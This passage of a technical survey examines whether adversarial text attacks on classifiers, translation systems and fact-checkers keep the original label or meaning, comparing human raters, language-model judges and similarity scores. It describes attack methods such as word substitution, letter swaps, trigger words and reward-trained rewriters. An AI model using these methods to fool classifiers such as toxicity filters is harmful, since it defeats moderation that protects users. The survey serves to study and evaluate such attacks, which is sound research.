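| PWWS | 226 | 74.8% | 18% | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 194 | 71.1% | 23% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 222 | 63.5% | 33% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 233 | 55.4% | 43% | 1.70 |
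| CLARE | 195 | 55.4% | 43% | 1.70 |

Small differences in this table could be due to chance. For TextFooler, the share of changed labels could be anywhere from zero to about 10%. But the gap between the first four attacks and the last three is much too large to be due to chance.

BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack get their replacement words from a language model that fills in a blank from the surrounding text. A word with the opposite meaning often fits just as well. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a large collection of attacked texts, includes a review in which BAE changed "dissatisfied with the movie" to "satisfied with the movie". The classifier's output changed to positive, but the review had arguably become positive too.

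Dyrmishi and colleagues remark that readers did hardly better than chance on the two worst attacks. But readers judging every text with their usual accuracy would also have matched the original label about 55% of the time if 43% of the labels had clearly changed, so this result doesn't show that they were guessing.

### People as attackers

For *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes and colleagues had people write the attacks and told them to preserve the meaning. Only 58% of the reviews that fooled the classifier kept their sentiment. Programs attacking the same 170 film reviews preserved sentiment more often: 93% for TextFooler, 86% for a genetic attack, and 82% each for BAE and SememePSO (PSO in the table above).

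Failed attempts kept the sentiment more often than successful ones. Among the altered reviews that did not fool the classifier, 90% of those altered by people kept their sentiment, compared with 98% for the genetic attack and 97% for BAE. We would expect this if the classifier is usually right.

People also made far fewer queries to the classifier, averaging 11 for each successful attack that kept the review's sentiment, while TextFooler averaged 515. A program can try hundreds of near-synonyms to find one that makes the model misclassify the text, whereas someone who tries a dozen edits will probably make bigger ones. The web page where people worked also highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's output, which in a film review are often the words that express the opinion.

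### Same label, different meaning

TextFooler preserves labels well in both studies, although the crowd workers surveyed by Morris and colleagues had rated it poorly for preserving meaning. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, its average rating for meaning was 2.47, between "somehow" and "almost", but readers gave its texts the original label nearly as often as they did for unaltered texts. These results are compatible because rating meaning and choosing a label are different tasks.

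In an example from Mozes and colleagues, a reviewer calls a film one of the "dullest" ever. TextFooler changes the word to "neatest", and the classifier then labels the review positive. Someone asked whether the sentence still means the same should say no. But people who read the whole altered review gave it an average sentiment score of 1.0, the most negative possible, compared with 1.9 for the original. The rest of the review made the reviewer's opinion clear.

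A swapped word matters more in a sentence than in a review of several paragraphs. This may be why BAE kept 82% of the labels on full-length reviews but did badly on texts of up to 50 words.

Readers have to see both versions of a text to judge whether the meaning is the same, but it is better to show them only one when they judge the label, because a reader who knows that "neatest" replaced "dullest" may mentally restore the original. The format can change the results a good deal. When Dyrmishi and colleagues showed altered texts alone, readers found grammar errors in 54% of CLARE's texts and 24% of BERTAttack's. When they showed pairs and asked whether the attack had introduced errors, the figures were 16% for CLARE and 55% for BERTAttack. The ranking of the two attacks reversed, although the questions and texts were not identical.

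### Ratings with nothing to compare them with

Asthana and colleagues had people check 5,581 of the 1.5 million attacked texts in TCAB, which come from twelve attacks on three language models. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each text from 1 to 5 for how positive or how abusive it was. A text kept its label if the median, the middle one of the five ratings, was on the original side of 3. For most texts, a median of exactly 3 counted as a lost label. (The exception was a group of neutral tweets about climate change.)

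| Collection | Task | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change tweets | sentiment | 48.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | sentiment | 52.4% |
| SST-2 film review phrases | sentiment | 50.7% |
| Wikipedia discussion comments | abuse | 81.2% |
| Hatebase tweets | abuse | 80.7% |
| Civil Comments | abuse | 81.3% |

The sentiment figures are suspiciously low. Attacks that only misspell words should seldom change the sentiment of a film review, yet two of them, DeepWordBug and Pruthi, kept just 58% and 61% of the labels on SST-2. VIPER, which replaces letters with similar-looking characters, kept 35% on IMDB. A misspelling can occasionally produce a different word, as when an attack turned "moron" into "moon", but this can't happen often enough to explain these figures.

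On IMDB, 41% of the texts altered by TextFooler kept their labels, compared with the 93% that Mozes and colleagues found on reviews from the same collection. The 41% comes from only about 45 texts, but its margin of error of about 14 points is far too small to explain the gap.

Asthana and colleagues report no ratings of unaltered texts, so there is no error rate to put into the correction. If readers are right with probability a and give the original label to a share r of the altered texts, the general form for two classes is

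p = (a − r) / (2a − 1)

When a = 0.89, an error of one percentage point in r shifts the estimate of p by 1.3 points. When a = 0.6, the same error shifts it by 5 points, so careless readers make the estimate almost useless even when a is known. If all five workers had picked their ratings at random, the median rule would still have counted 32% of the positive and negative texts as keeping their label.

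The higher figures for abuse should also be compared with what a worker would score by giving the same answer every time. The attacks in this part of TCAB started only from abusive texts, since people rarely want a harmless comment to be flagged, so the expected answer was always above 3. A worker who always answered 4 would have matched every original label in the abuse collections, but only about half of those in a balanced collection of positive and negative reviews. Any tendency to give high ratings would therefore widen the gap between the two tasks.

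Part of the gap is probably real, because abusive comments often contain several insults. In one Wikipedia comment, TextFooler replaced "moron" with "cretin", and the classifier no longer flagged the comment. "Cretin" is still an insult, and the comment later accuses the other person of having little or no brain.

### Labels in dispute before the edit

Whether a comment is abusive depends on where each reader draws the line. Suppose that 60% of all readers would call a certain comment abusive. A randomly chosen panel of five will have a majority for "abusive" with probability

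10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

If the gold label is "abusive" and a new panel reads the unedited comment, the label will seem to have changed nearly a third of the time. Suppose an attack softens the comment a little, so that only 45% of readers call it abusive. The edit has had a real effect, but it would be odd to say that it flipped a definite true label.

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) had three annotators judge whether attacked comments were still toxic, and a fourth decided when they disagreed. The annotators judged 88.5% of a sample toxic. Changing "imbecile" to "knucklehead" left an insult in place, but changing "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks" turned an attack on Seattle's leaders into something like praise. Because the fourth annotator settled disagreements, readers can't tell from the final figure how many comments were borderline.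 Some of the 11.5% judged non-toxic may have looked harmless to these annotators even before the attack.

One way to deal with such labels is to start only from comments that nearly all readers call abusive. Another is to show the original and the altered comment to separate groups of readers and compare the shares who call each one abusive. The difference would show how far the edit moved opinion, and nobody would have to settle whether a borderline comment is abusive.

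### Turning several ratings into one label

Dyrmishi and colleagues counted each reader's answer separately. Mozes and colleagues collected an average of about three and a half ratings per text, on a scale from 1 to 5, and used the mean rating to label each review. They called a review negative if its mean was below 3 and positive if it was above, and dropped 80 texts with a mean of exactly 3. If a dropped text had lost any clear sentiment, leaving it out made the attacks look more valid than they were. For *Adversarial GLUE*, a collection of attacked texts for testing language models, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) required at least four of five annotators to agree on the original label.

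The outcome can depend on the choice of rule. Suppose five people rate an altered review that was originally negative, and their ratings are 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Count each answer separately | 60% of the answers match |
| Mean below 3 | mean is 3.2, so the label changed |
| Median below 3 | median is 2, so the label was kept |
| Simple majority | three of five say negative, so the label was kept |
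| Four of five must agree | text discarded |

The median and the majority give the same result unless a reader answers 3. With ratings of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, no answer has a majority, and the median rule counts the label as lost even though only one reader rated the review positive.

Combining readers' answers removes many individual mistakes. If each reader is right 88.78% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 96.5% of the time and a majority of five 98.8%. This may account for some of the difference between TextFooler's 86% from single answers and its 93% from averaged ratings. Combining answers does not help with a text that confuses everybody, because the readers' mistakes are not independent.

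Better readers would also reduce the errors. The graduate students in the study by Ivgi and Berant matched the gold label on 98% of unaltered IMDB reviews, compared with 88.78% in the survey of the general public. The two studies used different texts, so the students' training may not explain the gap. Judging whether a reviewer liked a film doesn't require a degree, and care probably matters more. Fluency made little difference in the survey, where native speakers gave the original label to 70.7% of altered texts and people with limited English to 72.4%. Expertise doesn't settle disputes about the rules either, since the experienced graders of school answers disagreed about which answers were wrong.

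### Discarding doubtful texts

Wang, Xu and colleagues wanted a clean set of test examples, so they were free to discard any text that looked doubtful. They discarded about 90% of the successful attacks, with averages between 86% and 96% on the five tasks. In their summary, they describe the discarded texts as ones that changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

The paper's breakdown doesn't support that description. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts before any annotator saw them. One filter rejected texts that did not fool all three of the models used to build the collection, and another rejected texts with more than 15% of their words changed. A text can fail either test and still have its original label. A text that fools BERT but not a stronger model, for example, still exposes a fault in BERT.

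Of the texts that reached the annotators, 30% to 40% failed because too few people agreed, and 20% to 30% because people agreed on a different label. Taking the middle of each range, 100 successful attacks break down roughly as follows:

- 70 fail the automatic filters
- 10 or 11 fail for lack of agreement
- 7 or 8 have a changed label
- 12 remain

The true label had clearly changed in about a quarter of the texts that people read, close to the corrected estimate of 22% from the sentiment survey. The tasks and attacks were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

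The rule that four of five must agree also rejects good texts. Annotators qualified for the work by getting at least 85% of a set of practice examples right. If five annotators with exactly that accuracy read a text whose label has not changed, at least four of them will be right with probability

0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 = 0.835

About one good text in six would be lost. This is acceptable when building a test set, but the share of texts that remain is not a validity rate.

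Filtering by agreement also affects the agreement figures reported for the finished collection. On film reviews, Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, rose from 0.26 to 0.52 after the filtering. Some rise was inevitable, because the filter removed the texts on which people disagreed most. Wang, Xu and colleagues also report that a randomly chosen annotator matched the majority between 85% and 92% of the time on average, depending on the task. The expected figure could not be below 80%, because at least four of the five annotators agreed on every remaining text.

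In the final collection, 1,760 of the 4,978 test examples (35%) did not go through this check. Some kinds, such as those that add a random web address to a sentence, were treated as valid because of how they were made. Others were accepted because people had written or checked them for earlier datasets.

### Language models as readers

Human labels are expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead. *LBA* uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and defines the consistency rate as the share of adversarial texts to which GPT-4o gives the gold label. The table compares this rate with the accuracy of ten volunteers. Five attacks on BERT produced the texts from two collections of film reviews, IMDB and MR, which consists of single sentences.

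| Attack | MR, GPT-4o | MR, volunteers | IMDB, GPT-4o | IMDB, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

GPT-4o and the volunteers never differ by more than about four points, but they read different texts. The attacks had 50 queries per text on MR and 400 on IMDB to produce the texts for GPT-4o, and 100 and 700 for the volunteers. With more queries, an attack can usually succeed with fewer changed words. Similar averages also don't show that the two would agree on particular texts. Two readers who each match the gold label 70% of the time could still disagree on as many as 60% of the texts.

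GPT-4o gave the gold label to 91.5% of the original MR sentences and 93.3% of the original IMDB reviews. Correcting with these figures suggests that LBA changed the true label of about 30% of the MR sentences and under 2% of the IMDB reviews. Length probably matters here too, and LBA changed 14% of the words in the MR sentences but only 4% in the IMDB reviews.

This calculation assumes that GPT-4o makes no more mistakes on attacked texts than on ordinary ones. That is hard to believe, because attacks on GPT-4o in the same paper fooled it on about 72% of the MR sentences tried. Those sentences were aimed at GPT-4o, so the texts aimed at BERT will have fooled it less often. But the scoring is inconsistent, because an answer from GPT-4o that differs from the gold label counts as a successful attack when GPT-4o is the target, and as a change in the text's true label when GPT-4o is the judge.

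A judge that shares the target's weaknesses will therefore reject some of the best adversarial texts, namely those that fool several models while people still see the original label. *TaeBench* provides evidence that this happens on a large scale. In the last step of their filtering, Zhu and colleagues kept a comment only if two models, a small language model from Mistral and a classifier trained on human labels, both called it toxic. This reduced the collection from 401,782 comments to 264,672. According to human annotators, the toxic share rose from 88.0% to 94.2%. The number of toxic comments was then

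before: 0.880 × 401,782 ≈ 353,000

after: 0.942 × 264,672 ≈ 249,000

The filter removed about 137,000 comments, and people judged about 104,000 of them, or three quarters, to be toxic. These numbers are rough because the percentages behind them come from samples of 200 comments. Still, most of the removed comments were ones that people found toxic and at least one model did not, which is what an attack on a toxicity filter tries to produce.

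When an attack can keep rewriting a text until a model approves it, the model errs instead by approving texts it should reject. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used Llama-3-70B to check similarity in this way and found that it had given high scores to spam messages cut down to fragments.

A model's judgements can be useful despite such errors if researchers measure how often it is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring two rates on a sample with human labels. Applied to label preservation, q₁ is the probability that the judge recognizes a label that was kept, and q₀ the probability that it recognizes one that changed. If the judge reports that a share r of the labels was kept, the corrected share is

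(r + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the correction changes a reported 66% to 60%. When both rates equal a, it is the same as the correction for human readers.

The human sample has to consist of attacked texts, because a judge that labels ordinary reviews accurately may still mislabel texts designed to fool a model. The judge's error rates may also differ between attacks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models under evaluation without justifying it, and the same caution applies to comparing attacks. If GPT-4o had also labelled the 50 texts per attack and dataset that the volunteers read for LBA, the researchers could have roughly estimated both error rates for each attack.

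## Translation, where there is no class to preserve

A sentence has many correct translations, so there is no single class label to check a translator's output against. Class equivalency would have to mean that the altered sentence has the same set of acceptable translations as the original, which is close to requiring the same meaning. Changing "Saturday" to "Sunday" in a football report doesn't change its topic label, but it does change the correct translation.

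Because translation has no class label to preserve, some researchers require the altered source sentence to keep its original meaning, while others let the meaning change and judge the translation against the altered sentence.

### Preserving meaning in the source and destroying it in the translation

In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) require an adversarial text to keep the original meaning in the source language but lose it in translation. They point out that without the first requirement, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid attack on "he's very adversarial", although it means the opposite.

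Their measure uses a reference translation y written by a person, the system's translations M(x) and M(x') of the original and altered sentences, and a similarity score s between 0 and 1. Source similarity is s(x, x'). The relative fall in target similarity is

d = (s(y, M(x)) − s(y, M(x'))) / s(y, M(x))

They set d to 0 if the altered sentence gets a translation at least as close to the reference. Dividing by the original score makes results comparable between languages, because scores start lower for languages that are hard to translate. The success of an attack is the sum

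S = s(x, x') + d

and the threshold is 1. The source has lost 1 − s(x, x') of its meaning and the translation has lost d. The attack exposes a fault if the translation lost more than the source did:

d > 1 − s(x, x'), which is the same as s(x, x') + d > 1

Suppose that similarity is the share of words that stay the same, and that a perfect translator turns the three words of "he's very adversarial" into three words that match the reference. Replacing "adversarial" with "friendly" keeps two thirds of the source, and the translator correctly changes one word in three, so S = 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, which does not indicate a translation failure. But this works only if the same share of words changes in both languages. If the target language needed just two words for the sentence, the correct translation would change by half. S would then be 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17, and the perfect translator would seem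 to have failed.

Michel and colleagues compared three attacks, each of which changed three words per sentence. The first could use any replacement word. The second was limited to the original word's ten nearest neighbours in the translation model's embedding. The third swapped neighbouring letters inside a word, or repeated its last letter, so that the result was not in the model's vocabulary. In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the first attack replaced "pourquoi" with the French for "building", the second with the French for "interrogate", and the third with "puorquoi".

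The table shows the results for French-to-English translation by an LSTM, an older type of neural network, with a fixed vocabulary of 40,000 words.

| Attack | Source similarity | Relative fall in target similarity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Swapped letters | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The attack that could choose words freely damaged the translation most, but it damaged the source just as much. The experiment covered twelve combinations of source language, network type and vocabulary. The letter-swapping attack scored above 1 on average in all twelve, the nearest-neighbour attack in none, and the free-choice attack in one, where it was barely above 1.

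Swapping letters works so well here partly because a network with a fixed list of words replaces every unknown word with the same symbol. A misspelled "pourquoi", which a French reader would still recognize, therefore becomes indistinguishable from any other unknown word. The relative fall was smaller, 0.198 instead of 0.236, for a version of the LSTM that builds words from smaller pieces.

### chrF as a measure of meaning

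All these figures come from chrF, a score that compares texts by their characters. It lists every run of one to six characters in both texts. Precision, P, is the share of runs in the new text that also occur in the reference text, and recall, R, is the share of runs in the reference that also occur in the new text. Each is an average over the six lengths. The version that Michel and colleagues used gives more weight to recall:

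chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

chrF can score a readable typo far lower than a word with the opposite meaning. "Juillet", French for July, and the misspelling "Jiullet" share all seven letters, three of six pairs, two of five triples, one of four runs of four, and nothing longer, so P, R and chrF are all 0.36. "Impossible" contains every run of characters in "possible", so R is 1. P is 0.72, which gives a chrF of 0.93. In a longer sentence, both changes would affect the score less because the other words would be unchanged.

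In one of the paper's own examples, the score is wrong about both the source and the translation. The attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". People can read this easily, but its source similarity is only 0.54. The system had translated the original as "This was in July 1969" and now produced "This is. in 1969", losing the month. Yet the relative fall is zero, apparently because the reference also begins with "This is". S is therefore 0.54, and the paper lists the attack as unsuccessful. By the paper's own criterion the attack succeeded, since the source kept its meaning and the translation lost part of it.

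Michel and colleagues checked chrF against human judgement. Raters scored sentence pairs from 0 (completely different meanings, or a meaningless sentence) to 5 (the same meaning in two well-formed sentences). They rated 900 French pairs of an original sentence and its altered version, and 1,200 English pairs of a reference translation and a system's translation. Two people rated each pair, and an expert decided when they differed.

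| Score | Correlation with ratings, French | Correlation with ratings, English |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared runs of whole words) | 0.415 | 0.357 |
| METEOR (shared words, stems and synonyms) | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| chrF | 0.586 | 0.497 |

chrF came out best, though its lead over METEOR in English could be due to chance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the score accounts for, which is about a third for chrF in French and a quarter in English. That may be enough to rank attacks by their averages over thousands of sentences, but it is too little to decide whether a particular sentence kept its meaning.

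For the French pairs with swapped letters, the correlation was only 0.383, compared with about 0.60 for each of the other two attacks. The score is therefore least reliable for the attack it ranks first. Michel and colleagues concede that a character-based score may favour swapped letters over replaced words. For Czech and German, METEOR rated the nearest neighbours closer to the original. Ranking swapped letters first is probably still right, because people read words with swapped inner letters fairly easily, whereas "interrogate" cannot replace "why" in a sentence.

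They also report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 0.78. That alone doesn't justify using 0.78 as a cut-off, because many lower-rated pairs may also score above it.

### Training on outdated translations

Michel and colleagues also trained the LSTM only on altered sentences, each paired with the translation of the original sentence. The table shows the French results, with chrF on a scale from 0 to 100.

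| Training sentences | chrF on ordinary text | Relative fall under letter swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 55.67 | 23.6% |
| Any word replaced | 53.39 | 25.7% |
| Letters swapped | 55.60 | 15.7% |

Training on text with freely replaced words made the translator worse on ordinary text and slightly easier to fool. The pattern was the same for Czech and German. Michel and colleagues think this probably happened because the old translation was no longer acceptable for many of the altered sentences. When they gave the original sentences equal weight in training, the loss of quality on ordinary text nearly disappeared.

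The loss on ordinary text is better evidence about label preservation than the gain in robustness from swapped letters, because the robustness test used the same kind of attack as the training. But sentences with random words also look less like ordinary text than sentences with typos do, which could account for some of the loss.

### Translating there and back

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, object that an edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence and still expose a fault. In October 2020, Google Translate produced the same Chinese sentence, saying that Biden had won, whether the English sentence contained "win" or "lost". A rule that the source must keep its meaning would exclude this case.

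They also show that an old reference can condemn a correct translation. In one Chinese sentence, an attack replaced "high and new technologies" with "high-level leadership" and "development" with "growth". The system translated the new words correctly, but BLEU against the old reference fell from 39.20 to 2.86, on a scale of 0 to 100. BLEU between the two Chinese sentences was 61.34. Putting these figures into the success formula gives

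0.613 + (39.20 − 2.86) / 39.20 = 1.54

so a correct translation would count as a resounding failure. BLEU did worst in the human check above, but with any score, an outdated reference remains outdated.

Zhang and colleagues do without a reference translation by translating the altered sentence x' into the other language and back. If f is the translator under attack and g translates in the opposite direction, the round trip produces g(f(x')), which they compare with x'. They count x' as adversarial if it comes back much more damaged than the original sentence did. The edit may change the meaning, since x' is compared only with its own reconstruction.

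Either translator can introduce the error in a round trip. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, show a Chinese sentence in which "light" has replaced "huge". The first translator, f, translates it well into English, but the second, g, translates the English badly back into Chinese. A single round-trip test would wrongly count this as an error by f.

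Their remedy is a second round trip that starts from the translation. Let y' = f(x'). They send y' back through g and forward again through f, and compare the result, f(g(y')), with y'. An altered sentence counts as adversarial if it meets two conditions:

loss of similarity on the first trip, relative to the original x > β

loss of similarity on the second trip, relative to the reference y < γ

If y' survives the second trip, g presumably handled it well, so the damage on the first trip must have come from f.

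| f on x' | g on y' | First trip | Second trip | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | damaged | intact | keep |
| wrong | wrong | damaged | damaged | discard, though f failed |
| right | wrong | damaged | damaged | discard, rightly |

The filter therefore discards some real failures to remove false ones. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that it can also lose real failures when f makes a mistake at the end of the second trip.

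The test can also accept false cases. Suppose f translates both "won" and "lost" as "won", as Google Translate did. It translates an altered sentence containing "won" correctly, but g wrongly translates the result as "lost". On the second trip, f translates "lost" as "won" again. The translation appears unchanged, so the test attributes the error to f, even though f translated the altered sentence correctly.

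The second trip removed 23% of the apparent successes for Chinese to English, 12% for English to German and 11% for English to French. The first condition was extremely loose for Chinese. It required a relative BLEU loss of only 1% (β = 0.01), which hardly amounts to a destroyed translation, and almost 99% of the training sentences passed it.

Lai and colleagues also corrected the outdated translations in training. When their program replaced "support" with "oppose" in a Chinese sentence, it made the matching change in the English one. Training on such pairs raised BLEU from 35.02 to 36.36 on a French test with real typos and slang. When they chose the pairs using only the single round trip, BLEU was 35.73. This suggests that the filter improves the training data, but it is only indirect evidence that the remaining sentences are real failures. Bilingual readers could have checked that on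 a small sample.

### Newer translators and misspelled words

Newer translation systems are much less vulnerable to typos than the ones in these experiments. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, swapped two neighbouring letters in a growing share of the words in English texts and had four systems translate the texts into French. They scored the output with COMET, a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation, and estimated how many COMET points each system would lose if every word had a swap.

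| System | COMET, clean text | Estimated loss, every word swapped |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS (small, one language pair) | 87.7 | 71.0 |
| NLLB (202 languages) | 88.1 | 21.8 |
| Tower (language model) | 88.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (language model) | 88.8 | 4.5 |

OPUS and GPT-3.5 translate clean text almost equally well, but when words are altered by swaps, OPUS gets far worse, while GPT-3.5, a long-superseded model, gets only slightly worse. Peters and Martins gave COMET the clean sentence as the source, which assumes that the swaps kept the meaning.

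GPT-3.5's result supports that assumption. English text with a swap in every word has a chrF of only 40 with the original, so by Michel and colleagues' formula, 60% of the meaning would be lost. GPT-3.5 could hardly have recovered nearly all of the meaning if most of it were gone, so chrF greatly understates how much meaning remains in misspelled text.

Peters and Martins also used social media posts paired with versions that people had cleaned up by hand. The person who edited each post has in effect confirmed that both versions mean the same thing, and the errors are ones that writers actually make. For English to German, translating the raw posts instead of the cleaned versions lowered estimated quality by 6.5 points for OPUS and only 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

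### Rewriting with a language model

Since typos do little harm to strong translation systems, recent attacks rewrite whole sentences. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to rewrite English so that it translates badly. The model is prompted to preserve the meaning as far as possible, but the only check on this during training is an embedding similarity threshold of 0.70.

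A rewrite can fail even that check and still pay off. Passing adds 0.5 to the reward and failing subtracts 0.5, and the researchers multiply this part by 0.8, so failing costs 0.8 points. The reward for difficulty is five times the drop in estimated translation quality, up to a limit of 2. A rewrite that fails the check therefore makes up the loss if it lowers the estimate by a further

0.8 / 5 = 0.16

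The finished model lowered the estimate by an average of 0.15 on the news, social media and other texts used in training. The researchers had tried giving more reward for higher similarity, but the model then made only minimal edits. They state that faithfulness to the original was not an explicit objective.

In the printed example, the original calls a celebrity's rebranding "another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people", and the rewrite calls it "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk". A phrase about selling luxury to ordinary people now means nearly the opposite.

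Ten native speakers of German then rated how accurately each translation reflected its source, on a scale from 1 to 100. The average rating fell from 56.5 for translations of the original sentences to 41.3 for translations of the rewrites. A change of meaning in a rewrite doesn't undermine this result, because the raters compared each translation with its own source. They did not judge whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, and the study's conclusion that the method preserves "approximate meaning" is based on the similarity threshold.

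A fixed similarity threshold is also unreliable across languages. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) altered the explanations of meaning that a language model receives as help with a translation. Some alterations were meant to stay close to the original explanation and others to depart from it. Average similarity to the original was 0.87 both for the close alterations in translation from Finnish and for the distant ones in translation from Korean. The paper also used language models to judge whether explanations meant to say the opposite contradicted the originals. The models found a contradiction in 63% of cases for Finnish and 87% for Korean. This check tests the intended change in meaning more directly than a similarity score does.

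### Judging the new text on its own terms

In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) abandon the original meaning. Their program replaces pieces of words until a model predicts that the text will be hard to translate, then makes further replacements to restore fluency. For example, "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today".

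No reference translation exists for such a sentence, so the researchers used scores that compare a translation directly with its source. On one of these, average quality fell from 0.93 to 0.82 over five languages and three translators. The drop for Gemini 3 Flash alone was 0.11. The texts still need a correct translation, but whether the edit preserved anything no longer matters, much as it doesn't matter for a spammer who writes a message from scratch.

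Many of the altered texts may not have a correct translation. Human raters gave the altered English texts 2.4 out of 5 for grammar, down from 4.0 for the originals, while their ratings of the translations fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, a difference that could be due to chance. One altered text describes methods that "will not mince to people who already have Type 1 diabetes". NLLB translated this into German as not being helpful to them, which Kalikman and colleagues count as an error, but a human translator who took "mince" for a mistake might well translate it the same way.

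A translator should repair a faulty sentence for some readers and reproduce the fault for others. *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021) makes this point about sentences with reordered words, which the systems it tested mostly translated as if the order were normal. A tourist would want the repair, but a teacher looking for a pupil's mistakes, or a court that needs to know exactly what a witness wrote, would want the fault kept.

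A direct way to check whether a text can be translated well is to ask a professional to translate it. Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had revised the texts up to ten times, looking at the target model's translation after each revision. The revisions could change the meaning, as when "Another one has been found!" became "Another rabbit hole of lies was found!" When the target was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the estimated quality of its translations fell from 89 to 77 out of 100, and to 57 when the attacking model could write texts from scratch.

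Professional translators then worked on the same texts, and other professionals who assessed their translations alongside Gemini's found very little difference. The assessors also marked some texts as untranslatable, mostly among those written from scratch. Zouhar and colleagues suspect that some of the texts are hard for people rather than for machines in particular, because the attacking model learned about difficulty from what people have written about human translation. Where a professional does no better than the system, a low score mainly measures the difficulty of the text. To show a fault in the system, one would count only the texts that a professional translated well and the system did not.

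## Fact-checking claims rewritten to persuade

Unlike translation, fact-checking has a class label, which is the verdict on a claim. Changing one number or name can reverse it. Much of the research uses FEVER, a collection of one-sentence claims about things in Wikipedia, introduced in *FEVER* (2018). Its gold labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". For the first two, the collection also stores the Wikipedia sentences that serve as evidence. An edited claim keeps its true label if the evidence still leads to the same verdict.

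### Weighting an attack by its correct claims

In 2019, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, proposed a score that penalizes attacks for producing faulty claims:

Potency(a) = c × average over all systems of (1 − f)

Here a is the attack, and f is a system's score on the attack's claims. The researchers used the share of claims for which the system found both the right verdict and the right evidence. The weight c is the share of the attack's claims that are correct, meaning they are grammatical, follow FEVER's guidelines and carry the right label. The researchers estimated c by checking about 100 claims from each attack.

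Researchers tested six fact-checking systems. One attack used 61 hand-written rules, such as turning "X is a Y" into "There is a Y called X". Most of these rules negated the claim, and the program then switched the claim's stored label too. A second attack used the search-and-replace rules of Ribeiro and colleagues, and a third swapped in synonyms and paraphrased the result by machine translation.

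| Claims | Average error, 1 − f | Correct claims, c | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Unaltered claims | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| Search-and-replace rules, best version | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Synonyms and paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

The paraphrases caused the most errors, but after weighting they ranked last, below even unaltered claims. Even the hand-written rules sometimes produced faulty claims. One turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

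A claim can fail for reasons unrelated to its label, so the weight c is not a validity rate. Some paraphrases, for example, broke FEVER's guidelines by replacing a name with a pronoun. Multiplying by c also assumes that systems err equally often on correct and faulty claims. In the paraphrase attack, 66% of the claims were faulty and the average error rate was also 66%, so if systems erred mostly on faulty claims, the attack might have exposed hardly any real failures. This problem affects the hand-written rules much less, because at least 53% of their claims must have been both correct and misjudged, however the errors were distributed.

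Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, used the same score, potency, to rank attacks in a public contest, and the organizers checked every submitted claim. Two teams caused almost the same average error, about 79% and 80% (potency divided by the share of correct claims). But 85% of one team's claims were correct and only 65% of the other's, so their potencies were 66.8% and 51.5%. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) still lists potency with and without the adjustment for correctness.

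### Trigger words that refute a claim

In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) tried to prevent an attack from producing faulty claims, whereas weighting discounts them afterwards. They started from an existing attack that searches for a single trigger word that changes a model's verdict when placed in front of almost any claim. They attacked a RoBERTa model (a successor to BERT) trained on FEVER.

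The search found words that change the truth of a claim. Its best triggers for turning "supported" into "refuted" were "only", "nothing" and "nobody". Negations made up 8 of the 18 leading triggers across all six directions between the three verdicts. Atanasova and colleagues point out that putting "none" in front of a true claim can make "refuted" the right verdict. That reading is generous, since a sentence with a stray "none" at the front is barely English, but a nonsensical claim is no better as an attack than one whose true label has changed.

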